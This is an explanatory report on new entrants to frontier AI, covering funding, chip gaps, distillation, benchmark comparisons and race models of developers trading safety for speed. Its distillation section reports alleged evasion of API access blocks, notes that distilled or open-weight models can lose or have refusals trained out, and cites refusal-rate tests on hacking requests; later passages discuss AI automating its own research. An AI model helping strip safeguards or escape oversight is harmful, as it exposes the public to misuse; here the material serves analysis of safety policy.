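# New developers entering frontier AI: how their risk tolerance and regulation affect safety

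## Who the new developers are and how they reach the frontier

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks in many fields. The established developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which lead in capability in late 2026. A new developer, or newcomer, is any other organisation, whatever its age or size, that builds or is trying to build models at or near the frontier. Amazon and Meta are newcomers under this definition, and so is a start-up with a few dozen staff.

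New developers matter for safety because one of them might build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. People could lose control of such a system, or someone could use it to cause mass harm. Much of the risk depends on how long the developer tests the system and what would make the developer stop.

Risk tolerance is the chance of disaster a developer will accept for a given chance of success. Suppose two companies agree that a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, and one releases it while the other waits. They differ in risk tolerance. If they disagree about the probability, they differ in judgement, and a cautious company that badly underestimates a danger can do as much damage as a bold one that estimates it accurately. Skill also matters, since some teams are better at making models work as intended.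 A new developer has its own risk tolerance, judgement and skill, and its entry may also change how other developers behave.

A new developer can join the leading AI laboratories within about five years, but it can also lose that position quickly. OpenAI began in 2015, a year after Google bought DeepMind, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) describes OpenAI as the clear market leader by mid-2023, with Google DeepMind close behind and Anthropic as a further contender. It also lists Inflection AI among the leading laboratories, but Inflection lost most of its staff to Microsoft the following year.

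### Where the money comes from and what it is for

Very rich founders fund some of the new developers. Elon Musk started xAI, which makes the Grok models, in 2023, and his rocket company, SpaceX, absorbed it in 2026. A company like this can raise billions on its founder's reputation, and the founder's attitude to risk may then determine the company's.

Large technology firms can draw on the profits of older businesses. Meta has its Muse Spark models. Amazon, which is also a major investor in Anthropic, released a model called Ergo on December 1, 2026. It has 1.1 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and is the company's first open-weight model developed in-house, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. Amazon promotes Ergo as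 a way for customers to have more control, since they can run it on their own hardware and adapt it with their own data.

Chinese developers are known for publishing their models' weights. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models) and Z.ai (maker of GLM) began as start-ups, and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is a large e-commerce and cloud-computing company. Mistral, based in Paris, is the main European entrant. It also publishes weights, and it sells what it calls sovereign AI, models that governments and companies can run on infrastructure they control.

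Some governments pay for entry directly. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a state research body, built the Falcon models, which by 2023 outperformed Meta's LLaMA on some benchmarks, as Vipra and Korinek noted. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up an AI company, Humain, in 2025. The Gulf states have ample capital and energy, but so far other developers have not treated their models as a standard for comparison.

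Some start-ups aim directly at superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 to build it without building anything else first. Former DeepMind researchers founded Reflection AI the same year with a similar ambition, but that company released an open-weight model, Beam, in October 2026.

These categories overlap. Since the merger, xAI has been both a founder's project and part of a large technology company, and Mistral depends on governments as customers though no state runs it. In every category, a developer's home jurisdiction determines which safety laws bind it and, for Chinese developers, which chips they can legally buy.

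### What it costs to get in

There is a standard economic argument that few new developers will reach the frontier. Training a model has a large fixed cost, F, while answering each additional query costs very little, c. The average cost over q queries is therefore F/q + c, which falls as a company gains customers, so the biggest company has the lowest average cost. Vipra and Korinek added the first mover's head start and a shortage of the main inputs (chips, data, talent), and concluded that the frontier tends towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. They expected fierce competition behind the frontier. They were arguing against a leaked May 2023 memo in which a Google engineer claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had any real barrier against competitors.

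Three years later, three developers lead and many others are slightly behind them. The theory leaned towards a single leader, so its forecast for the second tier has been more accurate than its forecast for the first.

Mistral Large 4 is a useful example of what it costs to enter that second tier. Mistral trained this one-trillion-parameter model from scratch on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in about two months (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). That is roughly 5.8 million chip-hours, which would have cost about $23 million at an assumed rent of $4 per chip-hour. Many companies could afford that, but the figure leaves out a lot, including salaries, data, failed experiments, and the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that Mistral continued after the preview.

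DeepSeek's famous figure of $5.6 million for its V3 model has the same defect, because it covers only the final training run and not the research that led up to it. US security agencies also object that the figure excludes the cost of data they accuse DeepSeek of extracting from American models.

It is harder to say what established developers spend on a training run, because they do not publish their training compute on any uniform basis. Their income gives some idea of what they can afford. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the revenue growth of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in the first part of 2026. Revenue pays for the chips used to train better models, which then bring in more revenue. A newcomer without customers has to get that money from a founder, a parent company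 or a state.

Staff seem to be a lower barrier than money. Franzen reported that Mistral's chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, built its research team up from three people to about 300, and several newcomers began with experienced people who had left DeepMind or OpenAI. New developers also benefit from published methods such as the transformer, which Google researchers invented and which underlies current language models. Mistral Large 4 uses another widely known technique, a sparse architecture in which only 49 billion of its trillion parameters are active at a time, which makes it cheaper to run.

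### The compute gap

The newcomers differ most in their chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) compares one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips.

Satellite photographs of the cooling towers and chillers at Horinger show how much heat each building can shed, which indicates its power capacity. Together with the dates when the buildings came into use and Huawei's chip sales, these capacities suggest that Horinger holds about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100, the Nvidia chip commonly used for comparison, while Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 have about 2.5 times. Horinger's chips are therefore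 equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing power as the central estimate, and about eight times as much as the top of the interval.

Horinger is also expensive. Epoch AI's data page *Huawei Horinger* gives a capital cost of $6.4 billion so far, and projects $13.3 billion and 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

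A shortage of chips, rather than power, limits China's AI developers, mainly because of US export controls. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracked more than 1,000 Chinese data centres with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States. That gap of a little over two to one is far narrower than the one between Horinger and Colossus 2, but the totals include every type of data centre and don't account for chip quality. Huawei makes fewer chips than Nvidia, and each is less powerful. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's total output of compute is roughly 25 times smaller. The programming tools for Chinese chips are also buggy and poorly documented, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep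 preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them. Some already claim to train without them. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible.

So the barrier is partly a political decision, and Washington could lower it. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping export controls, estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

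None of this shuts out newcomers in general. One of them owns the largest AI data centre in the world. Mistral's 4,000 chips equal about 10,000 H100s, an eighth of Horinger's capacity and less than 1% of Colossus 2's. A chip shortage as severe as China's does not stop developers from training a good model. It is probably more of a constraint afterwards, when they want to run many experiments at once, train several large models a year and serve millions of users.

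### Distillation

A developer short of chips can save some of the work through distillation. This means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger existing model, the teacher.

1. The developer collects a large set of prompts covering the skills it wants, such as programming problems or legal questions.
2. It sends them to the teacher, usually through an API (the paid interface by which other programs query a model), and stores the answers. Where it can, it also gets the teacher to write out its reasoning.
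3. It throws away bad answers, for instance by running the code or checking the arithmetic.
4. It trains the student to reproduce the rest. If x is a prompt and y₁, y₂, … are the successive word fragments of the teacher's answer, training adjusts the student so as to shrink the sum of −log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁). That sum is small when the student gives a high probability to each fragment the teacher actually wrote.

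In standard distillation, the student model also learns from the probabilities the teacher model gave to all the tokens it did not choose. An API seldom provides those probabilities, so a company copying a rival's model mostly has to train on the text.

In distillation, the student model learns the teacher's behaviour on the kinds of prompt in the training set. It does not receive the teacher's parameters, and skills the prompts don't cover transfer weakly if at all. The student must already be a competent language model, so distillation shortens the last and most secretive part of the work, but the developer still has to pay for most of the training.

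A student model trained on a teacher model's outputs may or may not learn the teacher's safeguards. If the prompts include dangerous requests and the developer keeps the teacher's refusals, the student will learn to refuse. But a developer who wants coding skill has little reason to include such prompts, and a filter that discards unhelpful answers will also discard refusals. Training on the teacher's outputs also can't reproduce protections outside the model, such as separate programs that screen requests and staff who watch for suspicious accounts.

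Mistral tested how often open models refuse malicious requests about hacking. Moonshot's Kimi K3 refused 94% of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 87% and DeepSeek's V4 Pro 51%, compared with 97% for Mistral's own model. US agencies accuse all three Chinese companies of distilling American models. If distillation always preserved safeguards, or always lost them, the three refusal rates would probably be closer together. The spread suggests that each developer's own later training determines how often its model refuses. The evidence is limited, because Mistral competes with these companies and its test covers only one kind of danger. Users can also train the refusals out of a model if its weights are open.

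In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai took billions of tokens (word fragments) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models from late 2024 onwards, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but object to the scale and method of these campaigns. The companies allegedly got round geographic blocks through a grey market of resellers known as transfer stations, and saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

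In the advisory, the agencies date DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the models it copied includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. They may mean later versions or later campaigns. This inconsistency does not refute the general charge, but it is a reason not to rely on the details.

Chinese officials said in talks in July that distillation is a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). It is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and government documents and found that the practice is spreading and becoming more sophisticated. In an earlier review of more than 80 papers and patents, Reuters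 found that military researchers also use it, as reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

It is unclear how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, Chinese models can never get far ahead of the models they are distilled from, and American companies could slow them down by protecting their APIs, or by subtly degrading the answers they give to suspected distillers, as the agencies recommend. If the other two are right, these measures would gain American companies a few months at most.

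Mistral offers a rough check on how much illicit distillation matters. The agencies did not accuse it, and it advertises a model with a clear lineage, trained from scratch in Europe. On FrontierCode 2.0, a private test of whether a project's maintainer would accept a model's code, Mistral reports 19.7% for its Large 4 model, 19.3% for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, 17.8% for GLM-5.3 and 17.3% for Kimi K3. Mistral got a similar score with 4,000 chips and, as far as anyone has alleged, no illicit distillation. This fits better with distillation being "one factor among several", though a single company's choice of benchmark cannot settle the question.

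### How far behind, and whether the door is closing

When Amazon released Ergo, it published scores for a wide range of open and closed models. Two of the columns are for public tests, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench Science. For the other two, Amazon used tasks from its own businesses and kept them out of Ergo's training data.

| Model | Developer | DeepSWE | Amazon's software tasks | Amazon's very long tasks | Terminal-Bench Science |
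|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 75.2 | 78.7 | 72.6 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 71.3 | 85.3 | 60.1 | 61.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 71.2 | 80.8 | 44.9 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 69.2 | 55.3 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 77.9 | 58.6 | 13.1 | 35.7 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 74.2 | 65.4 | 20.5 | 21.3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 59.1 | 39.4 | 7.5 | 3.1 |
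| Muse Spark Open | Meta | 56.6 | 28.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Beam | Reflection AI | 42.0 | 26.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro beats every established developer's model in the table on DeepSWE, but it falls 20 points or more behind Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on Amazon's private tasks, which no outside developer could have prepared for. Public tests seem to make newcomers look stronger than they are, either because developers tune for them or because the tests have become too easy to separate the leaders from the rest. Amazon's private tasks may also overstate Ergo's ability, since Amazon both wrote the test and trained the model. Scores also vary with who runs the test. On the public Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mistral reports 41% for its model, while Amazon reports 30% for the same model.

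GPT-5.5's release date provides a rough way to measure the gap in months. OpenAI released the model on April 23, 2026, according to LLMBase, a site that compares models. Amazon's Ergo came out a little over seven months later and beats it in every column, so Amazon's lag behind OpenAI on these tests is shorter than that. Mistral released its weights in late October, six months after GPT-5.5, and matches it only on the very long tasks. Meta and Reflection AI are further back. The best newcomers are therefore roughly half a year or somewhat more behind, though established developers also have models they have not released.

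A lag of half a year can still mean a large difference in performance, however, because the leaders improved greatly between spring and autumn. On the very long tasks, Ergo scores nearly three times as high as OpenAI's April model, and Claude Fable 5.2 scores three and a half times as high as Ergo.

One likely reason is that AI now does part of the research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, with access to internal data on performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI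 and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it. The same article reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 times when other laboratories' models are included. Work without clear right answers may not have sped up as much.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

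Suppose a newcomer trails the leader by seven months while both improve by one unit a month. The leader then doubles its pace and the newcomer does not. A year later, the leader is 19 units ahead, up from seven, but the newcomer is only nine and a half months behind, because that is how recently the leader passed the newcomer's current level. Measuring the gap in months can therefore make it look stable while the difference in capability nearly triples. The table already shows a somewhat similar pattern.

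METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) extends METR's result with what he calls a naive extrapolation, under which AI could be improving itself without much human help in less than a year. If that happened at one laboratory first, late entrants might never matter again. An interval that starts at 1.1 is weak evidence for this scenario, but it does not rule it out.

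However, newcomers can rent versions of the leaders' AI research assistants that are only slightly out of date. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development while it was distilling Claude models. Distillation also works better when the model being distilled is stronger. Mistral raised its Terminal-Bench 4.0 score by 13 points with only three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Know-how also leaks, as Anthropic evidently expects. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

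The opportunity for new developers to reach the frontier would close faster if the leaders kept their best models to themselves for long periods, or ran them on a scale that nobody else could match. AI systems that do research need chips both to run on and to test their ideas. Amazon and SpaceX have plenty of chips and could probably set up similar automated research within a year or so of the leaders. DeepSeek and Moonshot would find this much harder because of export controls, however good their engineers are.

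## How the number of competitors changes safety choices

One more developer can make the others less careful even if its own risk tolerance is average. No race to transformative AI has finished yet, so researchers study this effect mainly with race models, in which competitors trade safety for a better chance of winning. In most of these models, more competitors mean more danger, but in Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), recklessness is worst with two competitors and falls as others join.

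### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that several later papers start from. In the model, n developers compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability c, which represents its talent, money and equipment and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ. Each then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk, because the losers never finish their AI.

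A developer gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of an enmity of 0.4, meaning that a developer considers a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster. A second number, µ, measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is 1, the weakest possible developer can match the strongest by dropping all its precautions, but when µ is 4, dropping them closes only a quarter of the gap.

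Suppose first that no developer knows its own capability or anyone else's. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when research groups knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. All n developers choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one developer cuts its safety level by a tiny amount, ε.

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, however many rivals it has.
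2. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of es. The expected gain from the cut is therefore εes/µ.
3. The cut also makes its own AI more dangerous, but this only matters if it was going to win anyway, which has probability 1/n. The expected loss is ε/n.
4. The developers are in equilibrium, meaning that none of them gains by changing its choice alone, when the gain equals the loss. That gives es/µ = 1/n, or s = µ/(en).

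The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en) if µ is less than en, and zero otherwise, where e is the developers' enmity and n is their number. The number of rivals affects the calculation only at step 3. A developer with many rivals will probably lose, so it will probably never face the consequences of its own carelessness, but a small cut in safety helps it just as much as it would with few rivals. Because e and n appear only as a product, doubling the number of developers changes the probability of disaster by the same amount as doubling their enmity.

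If each developer knows its own capability but nobody else's, the risk is 1 − (µ × n)/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) when µ is less than en − e + 1. For larger µ it is (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ). If everyone knows everyone's capability, the risk is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is less than e, and for larger µ one adds (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ). These formulas give the following probabilities of disaster:

| Whose capability a developer knows | µ = 1, e = 1, two developers | µ = 1, e = 1, five developers | µ = 4, e = 0.5, two developers | µ = 4, e = 0.5, five developers |
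|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own | 67% | 83% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 12% | 27% |

Extra developers reduce the risk only when each developer knows just its own capability. In that case, the risk falls from 4.7% with two developers to 4.0% with five. A developer takes full precautions once its capability c reaches en − e + 1, so only weak developers cut corners, and the strongest one always wins. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the fall to the winner being less likely to be weak when there are more developers. That is roughly right, but the threshold for full safety also rises, from 1.5 with two developers to 3 with five, so the chance that the winner cuts any corners increases from 14% to 24%. The overall risk still falls because, when all five developers are below the threshold, the strongest is usually close to it. On average it runs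 a one-in-six risk of disaster, compared with one in three for the stronger developer when both of two are below the threshold.

The benefit doesn't last as more developers enter. With the same µ and e, the formula gives about 3% for three or four developers, 6.4% for six and 12.5% for seven.

When all capabilities are public, safety depends on the gap between the two strongest developers, Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by going below s − Δ. The runner-up would then get at most s − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. It gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is above 1. With n developers, the average gap is µ/(n + 1), so adding developers narrows it and the leader takes fewer precautions.

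A newcomer therefore matters in this version only if it ranks first or second, because otherwise Δ stays the same. The average risk rises with n because every developer draws its capability from the same range, so each additional one has a fair chance of landing near the top. Today's best newcomers are roughly half a year behind, so their effect should be smaller than the formula implies, at least if the leaders know how far behind the newcomers are. The leaders know this only in part, because developers publish benchmark scores but also have unreleased models.

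Armstrong and his co-authors recommend encouraging developers to merge. Bova and colleagues instead suggest reducing enmity through a windfall clause, in which developers promise to give away a share of any enormous profits from transformative AI. If developers pledge half their profits to causes they consider only 20% as bad as a disaster, their effective enmity falls by 44%. In the no-information case, that would offset an increase from five developers to nine. But the version Bova and colleagues analyse takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so a single newcomer could block it by refusing.

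### Dividing one pool of resources

In the Armstrong model, each additional developer brings its own capability. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models developers that share a fixed pool of resources. They are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people, and each divides its resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a developer's chance of being first, and safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays arrival.

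When more developers share a fixed pool of resources, such as chips and researchers, they spend more of it in total on speed and less on safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. A government could not prevent this just by holding the industry's total resources constant.

In the model, a developer can also expect to benefit from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, developers race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a developer whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026, an account of the work by the public policy school where two of the three authors teach).

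A made-up example shows how this can be rational. Suppose winning is worth 1 to a developer, a catastrophe is worth −10, and AGI has a 15% chance of causing one. Achieving AGI is then worth 0.85 − 1.5 = −0.65, so a developer without rivals would not build it. If a rival is going to build AGI anyway, staying out is worth −1.5, so winning the race is better, at −0.65. According to the school's account, this helps explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology and call for regulation while spending billions on it. A simpler explanation, compatible with the first, is that each of them believes their own company would be the safest winner.

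In the model, giving each developer more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the size of the market. Below the critical size, more resources can make AGI safer, because a well-resourced developer can move fast and still take precautions. Above it, they make AGI more dangerous. Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. This policy would benefit established developers, which is a reason to want stronger evidence than one theoretical model before adopting it.

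In this model, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer can improve outcomes in some environments, even though it adds a competitor. It offers a safer route to AGI and leads private developers to behave more cautiously. The benefit depends on the project putting safety ahead of speed. If a government funds an AI model to catch up with foreign rivals, it adds a competitor without this benefit.

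### A calibrated race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, models a race of this kind quantitatively. The race takes place during a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of N developers decides what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

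A catastrophe at any developer ruins all of them. Slower progress gives safety research more time, so another month of delay usually reduces the danger. Gan measures the danger as cumulative hazard, H, which is the sum of the monthly risks over the whole takeoff period. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). The value of a month, V, is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers H.

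The commercial leader wins a prize, Π, and every surviving developer also keeps a business worth B. The prize's share of the industry's total value is π = Π/(Π + NB). Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by exp(κ). In the calibration, κ is 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. Each month of delay reduces the value of profits by a fraction r, which Gan sets at 0.25%.

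Suppose N developers are level, and one of them is considering a month's delay.

1. Its own system becomes safer by V. In Gan's main version the industry's hazard is the average over all developers, so it falls by only V/N.
2. The delay costs the developer r, because its profits come later.
3. It also lowers the developer's chance of the prize by κ(N − 1)/N². Multiplying by Π and dividing by its expected stake, (Π + NB)/N, gives a proportional loss of κ(N − 1)π/N.
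4. The developer accepts the delay if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying through by N gives V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The right-hand side is the threshold that the benefit of a month's delay must exceed. If a common rule made every developer wait together, the threshold would be only r, because the full hazard would fall and no developer would lose ground. When developers race, a larger N raises both parts of the threshold, because each developer counts a smaller fraction of the danger it causes and has more rivals to take the prize from. A higher threshold leads to faster research, provided that V rises with the research share.

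| | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18.0 | 75% |
| Four developers racing | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three developers under a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Most of the values in the row for three racing developers are inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three developers would spend 50% on research. The increase from three developers to four looks small because four reach the maximum of 95%, so adding a fifth would change nothing in the main version.

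The results also depend on how dangerous AI is to begin with. If Gan starts from a 25% probability of catastrophe for three racing developers, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points compared with 69 in the main scenario. Below a starting probability of about 12%, no value of κ makes three developers choose a speed of 50%, because they would go faster than that even without a prize for being early. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5% to 10%, though those are not estimates for a full-speed takeoff.

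Averaging the hazard isolates the effect on incentives, but it also means that a fourth developer adds no danger of its own. As an alternative, Gan gives each developer its own fixed hazard. Each developer then takes into account the same fraction of the danger it causes, however many developers there are, and the prize's share of the total value shrinks as more join. The hurdle rises from 7.5% a month for two developers to 8.3% for three, then falls to 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five, so a fourth developer can make each of the others slow down.

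Total risk still rises with each added developer in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five, because the slowdown is too small to offset the added hazard. Going from three developers to four at an unchanged pace, for example, would add a third to the cumulative hazard, so each developer would have to cut its own hazard by a quarter to keep the total the same. This is a numerical finding, and other parameters could give a different answer.

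### Publishing everything, and slowing down alone

Many newcomers publish their models' weights, and one of Gan's results seems to favour them. If every developer publishes all its capability findings immediately, they share a single frontier and no one can get ahead, so the prize no longer rewards speed. A developer's extra research also moves everyone's progress and danger by the same fraction, 1/N. Each developer therefore weighs the full V against r, as it would under a common rule, and chooses the same very slow pace. Abolishing the prize for speed while keeping findings secret would reduce research less, to 0.33% of computing power instead of 0.06%, and the probability of catastrophe would be 12%.

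Real open-weight releases fall far short of sharing all findings. Gan notes that releases are delayed, developers keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use what is published. Weights also don't reveal everything that went into training a model, and the established developers keep their best methods secret. Gan also assumes that developers who share all their findings advance no faster than one of them would alone. If pooling knowledge speeds up research, as it usually does in science, some of the safety gain disappears.

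A developer might instead slow down on its own. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are fairly hopeful about this because, in their model, rivals respond to a credible commitment by slowing down too. Gan's calibration suggests that rivals would respond only weakly. If one of three developers cuts its research share from 50% to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement that a common rule would bring. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed.

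When one developer holds back, the number of developers affects whether its rivals do the same. The rivals become more likely to win, so an extra month's lead changes their odds by more, which tempts them to speed up. But it also adds proportionally less to what they already expect to gain, which tempts them to slow down. For small changes, they slow down if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2), where N is the number of developers, and speed up if it is smaller. Gan sets Π/B at 3. With two developers the threshold is 0, so the rival slows down, and with three it is exactly 3, so the rivals don't react to a small change. With four it is 8, so they would want to speed up, although in the main scenario they are already at the maximum. A newcomer could therefore give a cautious developer less reason to set an example.

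### When developers can watch each other

In Gan's model, each developer chooses one research share and keeps it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers who can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, below 1, and danger exists only while the more capable developer is ahead of safety knowledge. A developer's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a lower rate β with its rival's.

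If two tied developers race, their profits grow at α − β. If both advance at exactly the speed of safety knowledge, profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no danger. If getting ahead of safety knowledge brings a constant hazard λ, both developers are better off keeping pace with it when λ is greater than (1 − g)(α − β), the growth they give up. For example, if racing together adds 10% a year to profits and g is 0.4, the threshold is a hazard of 6% a year. A hazard above the threshold does not guarantee restraint, however, because a developer that breaks away alone gains α without losing β.

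Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only stable outcome when the hazard is low. At intermediate levels, racing and restraint can both be stable, and at high levels only restraint is stable. Fast progress on safety and patient owners also favour restraint.

Danger can deter developers in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but not in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In the latter, the catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, however large it is. The results differ because the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model can make itself safer by pausing while safety knowledge catches up, whereas a developer convinced that a rival will cause the same catastrophe anyway sees no safety benefit in waiting.

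The two-developer model also reverses the finding about information. Armstrong and colleagues found that developers took the fewest risks when they knew nothing about each other. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when a developer's new capabilities stay hidden until deployment, because the longer they stay hidden, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival can respond. Information about rivals increases risk when developers choose only once, since a leader that sees a close rival is pushed to cut precautions, but it helps sustain restraint when developers can watch one another and react. Today's situation is closer to the second case, because developers release new models every few months.

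The model includes only two developers. Restraint probably gets harder as more developers join, because each has more hidden work by others to worry about. A secretive newcomer would add more to that worry than an open one.

### What a newcomer brings with it

These models disagree partly because they make different assumptions about resources. Gan assumes that each additional developer brings its own computing power, which greatly affects the results. If four developers instead had to share the computing power that three had before, each would have three quarters as much. By Gan's equations, the takeoff period would be 19.7 months if they kept their research share at 50%, longer than the 18 months for three developers. If they raised that share to the 95% maximum, the period would be about 16 months, compared with 14.6 months if the fourth developer brought its own computing power. Sharing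 resources softens the effect of entry, but a large enough change in incentives can still outweigh the effect of sharing.

Real newcomers both draw on existing resources and add new ones. When former OpenAI or DeepMind staff found a start-up, they mostly move skill from one developer to another. SpaceX and Mistral train on Nvidia chips that other developers also want, so in the short run they compete for a limited supply. Over several years, though, their orders give Nvidia a reason to expand production. Huawei's chips are a clearer addition, because American developers would not otherwise use them. The fixed pool that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume therefore fits a new American start-up fairly well, but fits a Chinese developer with domestic chips rather poorly.

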